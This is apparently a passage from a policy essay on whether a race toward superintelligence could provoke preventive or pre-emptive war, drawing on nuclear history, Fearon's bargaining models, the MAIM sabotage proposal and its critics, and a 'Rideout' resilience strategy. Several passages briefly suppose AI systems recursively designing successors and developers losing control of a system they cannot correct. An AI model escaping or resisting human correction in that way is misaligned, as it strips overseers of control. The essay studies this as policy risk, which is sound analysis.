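The moral objections seem to have been real, but the United States also never had a good opportunity to attack. Until about 1950 it had too few bombs to win quickly, and by the time it had enough, the Soviet Union could do terrible damage to Western Europe in retaliation.

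### China as a target, 1963 to 1969

American planners next considered acting against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was negotiating a test ban in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials in Washington studied options ranging from sabotage to air strikes.

A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risk of an attack. In September President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, though they might reconsider if the United States and China were already fighting. China tested its bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium,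 so a raid on the plants they most suspected might not have stopped the test.

Restraint looks even better in hindsight. Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and China became an American partner against the Soviet Union. An attack in 1964 would have been based on an expectation of lasting hostility that proved wrong within eight years.

By 1969 the Soviet Union was considering an attack on China's nuclear programme. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb, though it could deliver very few weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops fought in March over an island in the Ussuri River. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The Nixon administration signalled that it would be deeply concerned by a Sino-Soviet war. China agreed to border talks that autumn, and the Soviet Union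 did not attack. Historians disagree on whether Soviet leaders were seriously planning a strike or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

### Osirak and Iran

The best-known preventive attack on a nuclear programme took place on 7 June 1981, when eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. France had sold Iraq the reactor, which was nearly ready to start. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, wanted to attack before it was running, because bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

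Scholars dispute whether the raid slowed Iraq down. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, argued in 2011 that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons option before 1981, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret programme to enrich uranium. Osirak was a poor source of plutonium because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have had access to it. Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam wanted a bomb anyway. Hal Brands and David Palkki found in captured Iraqi records that he hoped nuclear weapons would let him fight Israel on better terms. Both sides may be right. Iraq worked harder after the raid, but it had lost its reactor and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. That war and the inspections that followed did more than the raid to end the programme.

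Israel had a clearer success in 2007, when it destroyed a reactor that Syria never rebuilt. Iran was far more able to start again than Syria had been when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites and killing its scientists and military commanders on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen of the country's heaviest bunker-busting bombs on two Iranian enrichment plants. In an early assessment, American intelligence estimated that the attacks had set Iran's programme back a few months, while the Pentagon later said it was closer to two years. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade. Afterwards it suspended cooperation with the IAEA, so inspectors could not confirm where the uranium was. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger war.

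A preventive attack may have to be repeated, because buildings are much easier to destroy than knowledge or relocated material. In Fearon's model a war settles the dispute for good. But if an attack gains only a year or two, the attacker may incur the cost *c* several times and must also count the risk that the target will work faster and in secret.

For a statistical study published in 2010, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or consider it when the two countries had fought each other before, when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests differed greatly. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states act mainly when they feel acutely threatened by a particular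 country, rather than by the spread of nuclear weapons in general.

The United States and China partly fit this pattern. Their interests conflict and China is autocratic, but they have not fought each other since the Korean War. The study is also a weak guide to a conflict between them, because it examined attacks on programmes in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons.

### Striking first in a crisis

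Pre-emptive attacks come from fear that the other side will strike within hours or days. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, or because he thinks the other fears that he is. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

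A simple calculation shows when such fear is dangerous. Suppose a state would lose nothing in peace, 100 if it were struck first, and 40 if it struck first, because some of the rival's weapons would survive. It should strike if it thinks the chance of an imminent attack is above 40%. If nearly all the rival's weapons would survive, it would lose 95 by striking first, so it should wait unless it is at least 95% sure that an attack is coming. In the first case, a false alarm that raises one side's estimate to 30% may not start a war by itself, but the rival may see the resulting preparations and raise its own estimate too.

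In Fearon's harsher version, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. If each state has a 70% chance of winning by striking first and a 30% chance if it strikes second, the advantage of going first is 40 percentage points. With those odds, if each side's losses from war would equal only 10% of the value of what they are disputing, at least one side would gain by attacking however they divided it. If the losses would equal 30% for each side, neither would gain by attacking as long as each received between 40% and 60%.

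Fearon doubted that states often face the extreme case. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly valued striking first, they did not think the advantage of doing so made war unavoidable. Fearon thought a first-strike advantage more often makes war more likely by leaving less room for compromise. He also cited the political scientist Robert Powell's argument that rational adversaries would not fall into Schelling's spiral. Powell (2006) later traced preventive war and pre-emptive attack to the same basic mechanism, in which a state fears what its rival will do with an advantage that the rival cannot credibly promise not to use.

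### How a race to AGI could lead to war

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, applies this reasoning to AI most directly. It considers how large and sudden a shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. American officials would have misjudged the last of these in the case of China in 1964. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power quickly, and to give its first owner a lasting advantage. They still consider war unlikely in absolute terms.

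They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, although most warnings are about a desperate laggard. One likely reason is that a state with AGI has seen that it works, while a laggard has to rely on a forecast. The leader might also expect its AGI to make an attack easier and more reliable. If American companies built AGI first, the United States could be the more likely attacker, for much the reason Groves gave in 1946. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme during its own four-year nuclear monopoly, which somewhat supports the low overall estimate.

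Katzke and Futerman see more danger from the country that is behind. They argue that it would have options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. It might hope to stop an American superintelligence project with a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons. It would expect the United States to hesitate before replying with nuclear weapons, because both countries would want to avoid a nuclear war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly went to war. Such games show that people find this reasoning natural, but the players do not risk losing real cities.

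In their account, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how far the American project had got, or expected to win themselves. If rivals did not understand superintelligence, the United States would have little reason to race. A project of that size would be very hard to hide. A rival that expected to win would have to be so close that the United States had no time for safety work. Tight security could make an attack more likely. If American secrets leaked, rivals could keep up, but if the project was sealed off, they might see an attack as their only option. Sealing it off would also mean concentrating it in fewer places, which would make it easier to destroy.

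This argument treats a rival's understanding as all or nothing. A government that sees a 20% chance of superintelligence bringing military dominance has a good reason to spend billions on AI, but a much weaker reason to bomb a nuclear power. States would therefore race without attacking over a wide range of beliefs, though that range would shrink as AI systems became more capable and their importance harder to doubt.

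Other countries could also attack. Russia may have more reason than China to do so because it cannot otherwise compete in AI, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

### Whether the leader could promise restraint

The leading country could also avoid war by convincing its rivals that it would not use superintelligence against them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why this is difficult. Countries usually keep treaties partly because others can punish cheating, for instance by restricting trade, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from this.

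In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways round the problem. An American president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. But an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had overwhelming power. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and seemed to gain by it. Even a sincere president will leave office, and a successor may have different aims. Patell and Guest therefore also consider arrangements that would make an attack on another country's survival very difficult or impossible, though some of these depend on technology that does not exist.

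They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure what will happen. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it. In Fearon's model, the rival is the declining state. If its chance of winning might fall to 20% next year but will otherwise stay at 50%, then with a cost of 1 it gains by attacking only if it thinks the chance of the fall is above 22%. If it gives each of the three steps a 70% chance, given the ones before, the overall chance is 34% and it attacks. If it were persuaded that the United States had only a 40% chance of using the advantage, the overall chance would fall to about 20% and it would wait. Measures could therefore prevent a war even if no one fully trusted them.

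### Reasons to doubt an attack

Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has seen it. This scepticism makes them less likely to prepare for a loss of control, but also less likely to start a war over AI. The scepticism may not last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants governments to understand how powerful AI could become, but in *Import AI 430* (2025) he points out that, given the RAND findings, leaders who became convinced of this would have a stronger reason to attack.

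The most likely targets also have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. How strongly this deters an attack depends on how much leaders think they would lose by not attacking. In the earlier example, the whole prize is worth 10, and an attack is worthwhile only if the expected loss from it is below 4. If a conventional attack means a loss of 1 and a nuclear war a loss of 100, a 3% chance of nuclear war is enough to make attacking a bad choice. If leaders believe that losing the AI race would be as bad as a nuclear war, each is a loss of 10, and the chance would have to reach 30%.

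Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that leaders will sometimes accept such risks. In October 1962 Kennedy risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. But he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes his military advisers recommended, partly because the air force could not promise to destroy every missile. The crisis is therefore stronger evidence that leaders will run risks to prevent a shift in power than that they will attack. Still, nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. In June 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to hit long-range bombers at air bases deep inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries were already at war, so Ukraine had much less to lose than a state at peace.

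An attack might also fail. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, according to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher. An attacker that wanted only to interrupt one training run would need to hit fewer sites, but the developer could move the work elsewhere or restart it from a stored copy of the model. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading computing across protected sites with spare capacity, which would make an attack even less useful.

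The RAND essay adds that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Begin had a deadline in 1981 because the reactor was clearly going to start soon. A government watching a rival's AI programme would see only a series of better models. It would risk war over a danger that might never appear if it attacked early, but might face a rival that already had superintelligence if it waited for proof. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. But the best evidence of that would be inside the rival's laboratories, and spies might misread it or report it too late.

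### Taiwan

These doubts apply less to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and its most important chip factories are few and easy to find. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. An attack could still lead to war with the United States, which sells Taiwan weapons and might defend it.

China would also suffer less than the United States from losing the factories' most advanced chips, because American export controls have kept the best of them from Chinese companies. But an attack would only limit how fast American companies could expand over the following years, because their data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. To delay superintelligence much, China would have to attack years in advance, when it would have the least evidence that superintelligence was coming. As the Taiwanese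 chipmaker TSMC builds more advanced factories in Arizona, an attack on Taiwan would do less harm to American AI. That reduces the long-term incentive to attack but could tempt a worried government to act sooner.

A war over Taiwan would more likely begin for older reasons, such as a Taiwanese move towards formal independence or a Chinese decision to force unification. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would add to the existing tension and make a crisis more likely to turn into war. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that in a war over the island either great power might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force it to give in. AI sites could therefore become targets even if AI had not caused the war.

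Pre-emption would also be most dangerous in such a crisis. Chinese missiles already threaten American forces in the western Pacific, and Fearon, in the same volume, warns that AI could improve their targeting. American commanders might then feel they had to use their forces before losing them, and Chinese commanders might expect them to. Rendall and colleagues add that automated weapons would give leaders less time to decide, and that after a hidden cyberattack, a government might still trust forces that its enemy had sabotaged.

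Fearon thinks the fear of hidden sabotage could also discourage an attack, because commanders who cannot tell whether an enemy has penetrated their computers have less reason to trust a complicated plan. If both sides had this fear, war would be slightly less likely. Fearon puts more trust in spreading conventional missiles among submarines and mobile launchers that are hard to find, which would reduce the gain from striking first, whichever side was ahead in AI.

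## Deterrence by retaliation and by sabotage

Fearon's advice to spread missiles among submarines and mobile launchers comes from the theory of nuclear deterrence, which American strategists developed between 1946 and the mid-1960s. In March 2025 three writers on AI proposed a related arrangement called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, states would deter attempts to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, and many of the disputes about MAIM follow from that difference.

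### Forces that survive an attack

Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that atomic bombs had reduced the value of having more weapons than the enemy. If 2,000 bombs could destroy the enemy's economy, a country with 6,000 would gain little from the extra 4,000. The ability to hit back after a surprise attack mattered far more. Brodie wanted the United States to guarantee that ability before anything else, by keeping its retaliatory force independent of the cities, which an attack would probably destroy.

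Many officials later assumed that a large bomber force guaranteed retaliation. Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at RAND studied the bombers' bases in the early 1950s and found that a surprise attack might destroy much of the force on the ground. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Wohlstetter wrote that a retaliating force must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets despite any shelters. A force that is likely to fail any one of these requirements is a poor deterrent, however many weapons it has.

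Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and an attack destroys 95% of them, leaving 50. If launch orders reach 80% of those, 80% of the ones launched reach enemy territory and 75% of the ones that arrive get past the defences, 24 hit their targets. American officials disagreed about whether that much destruction was enough to deter. In the 1960s Robert McNamara's Pentagon wanted to be able to kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after absorbing an attack, which would have taken a few hundred large warheads, far more than 24. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history, so 24 would be plenty by his standard.

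The average number of surviving warheads can also be misleading. If the 1,000 warheads are on separate launchers, and each has an independent 5% chance of surviving, the chance that fewer than 30 survive is below one in 1,000. If they are on ten submarines with 100 warheads each, and each submarine has an independent 5% chance of escaping, the average is still 50, but there is a 60% chance that none survive. A flaw that disabled every weapon at once, such as one in the system that transmits orders, would be even worse.

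When both sides have second-strike capability, meaning they can retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither gains by attacking. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction (MAD). It depends on each side protecting its weapons but leaving its population exposed, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to restrict missile defences.

### Making the threat believable

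A country will probably retaliate if an enemy destroys its cities. A threat to start a nuclear war over something smaller, such as West Berlin, is much harder to believe.

Schelling's answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose a nuclear war may still choose to do something that could lead to one. Suppose the United States would lose 5 if it lost Berlin, and each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. American leaders would not start a war to save the city. But if sending a military convoy to Berlin creates a 3% chance of war, their expected loss from the war risk is only 3, so the threat to send it is believable. Soviet leaders face the same expected loss if they block the convoy, so if Berlin is worth 2 to them, they do better by letting it through.

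Schelling also pointed out that a threat must come with a promise. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he wrote that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person also hears "And if you stop I won't." Someone who expects to be shot anyway has no reason to stop.

These arguments give a list of what deterrence needs:

- **Survivable forces.** The defender can still carry out the threat after an attack.
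- **An attributable attack.** The defender can tell who attacked.
- **A clear line.** Both sides know what would bring a response.
- **A credible threat.** The other side believes the defender would act despite the cost to itself.
- **Safety for those who hold back.** A state that stays behind the line does not suffer the punishment anyway.

### What false alarms show

Nuclear deterrence also depends on governments not retaliating against attacks that never happened, which they have come close to doing. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off before officers confirmed that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. A faulty computer chip caused more false warnings the following June.

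On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack would involve far more and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the warning. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and officers activated the briefcase from which President Boris Yeltsin could have ordered retaliation. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the crews.

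None of these alarms led to an attack. In most cases a second set of instruments contradicted the first, so an optimist would say that the safeguards worked. But Petrov made his report without that check, and another officer might have judged differently. The peaceful outcome is also weak evidence of how safe the system was. If the chance of accidental nuclear war was 0.1% a year, the superpowers had a 96% chance of getting through 40 years without one. If it was ten times as high, they still had a 67% chance. Forty years without one therefore favours the lower figure by only about 1.4 to 1.

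Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike make false alarms less dangerous. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a government that expects to lose its missiles on the ground has only minutes to decide whether to launch them. A government with missile submarines at sea can wait to find out whether the attack is real, because it could still retaliate afterward.

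AI could affect both nuclear forces and the warnings of an attack. The Modern War Institute essay describes a long contest between hiding nuclear weapons and finding them. AI might find submarines from faint disturbances in the water, but it might also steer swarms of decoys that imitate submarines. Leads in this contest may be brief and hard to measure. Some governments may respond by automating retaliation. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that passes on launch authority if an attack cuts off the leadership, and North Korea announced in 2022 that its forces would strike automatically if an enemy attack endangered their command system. Automation makes retaliation more certain, but it may leave nobody to doubt a false alarm, as Petrov did.

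### The proposal to deter with sabotage

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. He proposed MAIM with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument concerns an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers.

If an American company begins a recursion and the Americans keep control of the resulting superintelligence, they may be able to overpower China. If they lose control, the system may endanger everyone, including China. China therefore has a reason to stop the project whichever outcome it expects. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that neither country would dare to make an open bid for dominance.

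They describe a ladder of possible responses that starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage of a training run, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres. The top rung is wider hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Climbing one step at a time would give the other side a chance to back down.

Several measures are meant to keep sabotage from escalating into war. Governments would discuss in advance which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals verify what the centres were doing. They would also avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival might mistake for preparing a bid for dominance. MAIM would leave a country's most valuable AI projects exposed to attack, whereas MAD left cities exposed and protected the weapons.

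In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticize Hendrycks and colleagues for blurring a prediction that states will deter each other by threatening sabotage with a recommendation that they should. The prediction and the recommendation need different evidence, because China might sabotage American AI projects even if this made war more likely, and MAIM might be a wise policy that no government adopts.

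Six months after the original proposal, Hendrycks answered his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). He and Khoja wrote that the parallel with MAD was mainly a teaching device, and that critics were wrong to judge MAIM by whether it met the conditions for nuclear retaliation. They compared MAIM instead with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which they called pre-emption, though those efforts were preventive. The comparison also leaves out the main obstacle to such action between great powers, the risk of nuclear retaliation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

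MAIM does not need every feature of MAD. For example, it does not need a force that survives a first strike, because the state doing the sabotage has usually not been attacked. But it still has to change a rival's decision by making a threat, so MAD's other requirements apply in some form. Unlike retaliation, sabotage also has a deadline. A submarine can respond days after an attack, but sabotage may come too late if the rival already has a working superintelligence.

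### Seeing a bid in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes four difficulties with monitoring a rival's progress. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to observe, but new algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing than they expected. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report, and research goes on in many places. Finally, the spying that MAIM requires would look like theft, because an agent who can judge how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods.

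A government could therefore miss a real bid or sabotage a harmless project. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes the stockpiling for a bid.

The second kind of error could be common even if the intelligence were good. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 large AI projects are bids for superintelligence, and that analysts correctly identify 90% of the bids and 90% of the harmless projects. They will raise the alarm about 18 real bids and 98 harmless projects, so more than four in five alarms will be false. The same arithmetic applies to missile warnings, but a government finds out within the hour whether missiles have arrived, while it might never find out that it had wrongly suspected a secret AI project.

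Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, because frightened governments with poor information would still be tempted to attack. They think agreed warnings and inspections would make mistakes less likely. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

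The first part of the reply is persuasive about inspections, which would help under almost any policy, but less persuasive about the threat of sabotage. A government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects may feel it has to act on an alarm that it would otherwise have investigated for longer. The second part depends on how fast a recursion would happen, and nobody has observed one yet. Even a slow intelligence service might have time to detect a recursion that took two years, but one that took three weeks could end while officials were still arguing over the first report.

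### Where to draw the line

A nuclear explosion on a city is unmistakable, but a company that gradually hands its research over to AI systems crosses no obvious boundary. Strategists call it "salami slicing" when a state takes what it wants in steps too small to justify a response. If AI does 40% of a laboratory's research this spring, 55% in the autumn and 70% a year later, a rival that planned to act when research became "fully automated" would have to decide which point in this gradual increase counted.

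*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that such a line is also too close to the danger. A company can legitimately build AI systems that write software without supervision, and it might need very little time to redirect them to improving AI. Drawing the line at an earlier capability is also difficult. Models tend to improve at many things at once, and even their developers cannot reliably predict what the next model will be able to do. Developers can also make a finished model considerably more capable by changing how they use it.

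Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets outside the rival's AI industry until the rival let inspectors in, though that would be much more dangerous.

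Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws with imprecise standards, such as those that require people to behave "reasonably". If talks failed to make a state's limits clear, its first small acts of sabotage would show the rival that it had crossed one.

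Ambiguity often deters, but the power grid is a helpful example mostly because everyone would notice a blackout. Two governments might disagree about whether an outage was severe enough to justify retaliation, but they would agree that it had happened, whereas they might disagree about whether a recursion had begun.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders can observe these activities far more easily than a laboratory's research methods. An earlier line would have a major drawback, since governments would be preventing advanced AI in general and giving up or delaying its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines if a recursion turned out to be very fast.

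In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests another way to make the line clearer. Countries would agree on safety and security standards for AI and reserve the threat of force for extreme violations. They would first have to reach that agreement, but a group of states enforcing published standards is less likely to look like an aggressor than one government acting on its own fears.

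### Whether sabotage would stop a project

A threat can deter by *denial*, convincing the other side that its plan will fail, or by *punishment*, convincing it that it will suffer even if the plan succeeds. Sabotage of an AI project is mainly denial. Abecassis doubts that it would work well enough, partly because an attack is unlikely to reach all of a country's chips. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises he took part in, teams playing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both sides but didn't stop either.

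When the prize is large, sabotage must be very likely to succeed to deter a state from pursuing it. Suppose a bid for superintelligence costs a state 10, which it loses if sabotage succeeds, and the state gets 0 if it holds back. The table shows the probability of successful sabotage at which the bid stops being worthwhile.

| Value of the prize | Sabotage alone | Sabotage plus a punishment of 90 if the bid fails |
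|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 90% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 91% |

A state that valued superintelligence at 1,000 would go ahead unless sabotage was almost certain to work. If sabotage was unreliable, the saboteur could also threaten punishment, but carrying it out would mean attacking things other than the AI project, which would increase the risk of war. Even a punishment of 90 would do little to deter a state that valued superintelligence highly enough.

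Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raise a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government threatened with sabotage risks little by continuing its AI project, because at worst it loses the project, which it would have to give up anyway if it complied. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country can avoid the destruction of its cities by refraining from attack.

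Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state. Sabotage could make the most dangerous methods less attractive, so that developers kept people involved in AI research instead of starting a recursion. A state that tried to protect itself would have to spend time and money on fortification, which would reveal its intentions. This is a good answer if the aim is to slow a race. A six-month delay would more than cancel a four-month lead, provided the rival did not suffer a similar delay. But slowing a race achieves less than deterring it, and the slowed state might strike back.

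The length of the delay depends partly on how concentrated computing is. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could hide data centres, put them underground or spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings too large to go underground easily and that give off too much heat. They add that the supply of advanced chips is fragile and that most laboratories have poor security. They seem to be right about current methods, but their argument will weaken if developers learn to train leading models with fewer chips or across more sites. A MAIM regime might encourage that research, because every threatened developer would want to become harder to hit.

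### Who would back down

The credibility of a threat to sabotage a nuclear power's AI industry also depends on how that power might respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's nuclear policy, published in 2018, left open a nuclear response to a very damaging non-nuclear attack. China might therefore be deterred from sabotaging an American project. They describe an alternative American policy of protecting AI projects, keeping rivals uncertain about the projects' progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They do not endorse this policy, but doubt that it is obviously riskier than a badly coordinated version of MAIM.

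Retaliation might be hard to aim, since an attacker could hide its part in a cyberattack or make another country look responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this does not matter, because the prospect of losing a project can deter a developer that doesn't know who would destroy it. They have a point about deterring the bid itself. But they also want early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and an anonymous failure in a data centre would not do that, because the victim might blame an accident or the wrong country. To give the warning, a government would usually have to let the rival know that it was responsible, and would then have to face retaliation.

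A threat to retaliate in kind may also fail to deter sabotage. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a country losing the AI race might happily trade its own AI projects for its rival's better ones, as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen. The leader would have to threaten something the laggard valued more, and the laggard might not believe the leader would escalate that far over a limited or deniable attack.

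Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the aggressive act is a bid to dominate every other country, which could count as an act of war. They admit that few people see AI development this way now, but expect opinion to change as AI's power becomes clearer. They note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But training a model is still an ordinary business activity, and the first government to fire a missile at a data centre would have to persuade its allies that the danger was real.

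Oscar Delaney later reviewed the debate for IAPS and estimated roughly a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought there was a 60% chance that China would act forcefully enough to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show how several fairly likely steps can combine into an unlikely outcome. Six months is also much shorter than Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would last. They hope it would hold for some years, until states could move to a more stable arrangement based on verification.

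In the most troubling case, China attacks American AI projects in earnest and the United States refuses to give way. The probability of this is about 17% by Delaney's figures. Sabotage looks more promising as a way to slow a reckless project than as a foundation for lasting peace, and the inspections that would make it safer do not depend on threats.

### Riding out the race

Nuclear planners distinguish between launching missiles as soon as a warning arrives and "riding out" an attack before deciding how to respond. A country can rely on riding out an attack only if enough of its forces will survive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to develop ways to counter the new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. Their priority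 is to avoid a strategic disaster whichever way AI develops and to keep future leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Rideout draws more on nuclear history than MAIM does, because it is meant to make attacks pointless, as Wohlstetter's dispersed bombers would have. It also requires less information, because a government using MAIM has to know how close its rival is to superintelligence, while spare data centres and well-hidden missiles are useful however close the rival is. If Americans were confident that they could survive coming second, they would have less reason to rush or to attack.

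MAIM would leave AI projects vulnerable so that each side could stop the other, whereas Rideout would harden the American ones. China might then conclude that sabotage would soon be impossible and act while it still could. Resilience is also expensive. Mueller observes in his earlier chapter that a country pays for most defences in advance, and that an attacker can look for any remaining weak point. His colleague Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance, which might make the hardening look less threatening.

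Rideout is weakest against loss of control. Resilient power grids and surviving submarines would help a country hold out against a human enemy, but they would not stop an American company from building a system it could not correct. Hendrycks and colleagues address that danger better, at least in theory, because under MAIM a foreign government could intervene when the developer's own government would not. Readers who fear Chinese domination most will probably prefer Rideout, while those who fear uncontrolled AI most have more reason to consider MAIM.

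### Speeding up to reduce uncertainty

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, would worry about both strategies if they prolonged the race. In her volume with colleagues, she argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when governments do not know what their rivals have or how they would react. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If countries reached AGI sooner and could see one another's progress, they would spend less time uncertain about their rivals.

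Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis before acting, for instance to estimate how a rival would respond to a blockade or whether sanctions would backfire. Rivals could agree on common methods of testing their systems without sharing the systems themselves. If their forecasts began to converge, each government would be less likely to misread the other.

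Brundage draws the opposite conclusion in the next chapter, because he thinks speed makes companies careless and crises more likely. Which conclusion is right depends on how much a faster pace would raise the danger in each year. Suppose the uncertain period would last 20 years at the slower pace, with a 1% chance of war each year. The total risk would be about 18%. Cutting the period to five years would reduce it to about 5% if the yearly risk stayed the same. If the yearly risk rose to about 4%, the shorter period would be as dangerous as the longer one, and above that it would be more dangerous.

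Kreps gives little reason to think that the yearly risk would stay low. She assumes that governments could follow each other's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power, but countries racing for a military advantage have strong reasons to hide both. She recognises this and hopes that rivals would reveal a little at a time. She also expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so by her standards even a rapid advance might leave time to build trust. That same year, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If his forecast is closer to the truth, the uncertain period is already short, and shortening it further would save little.

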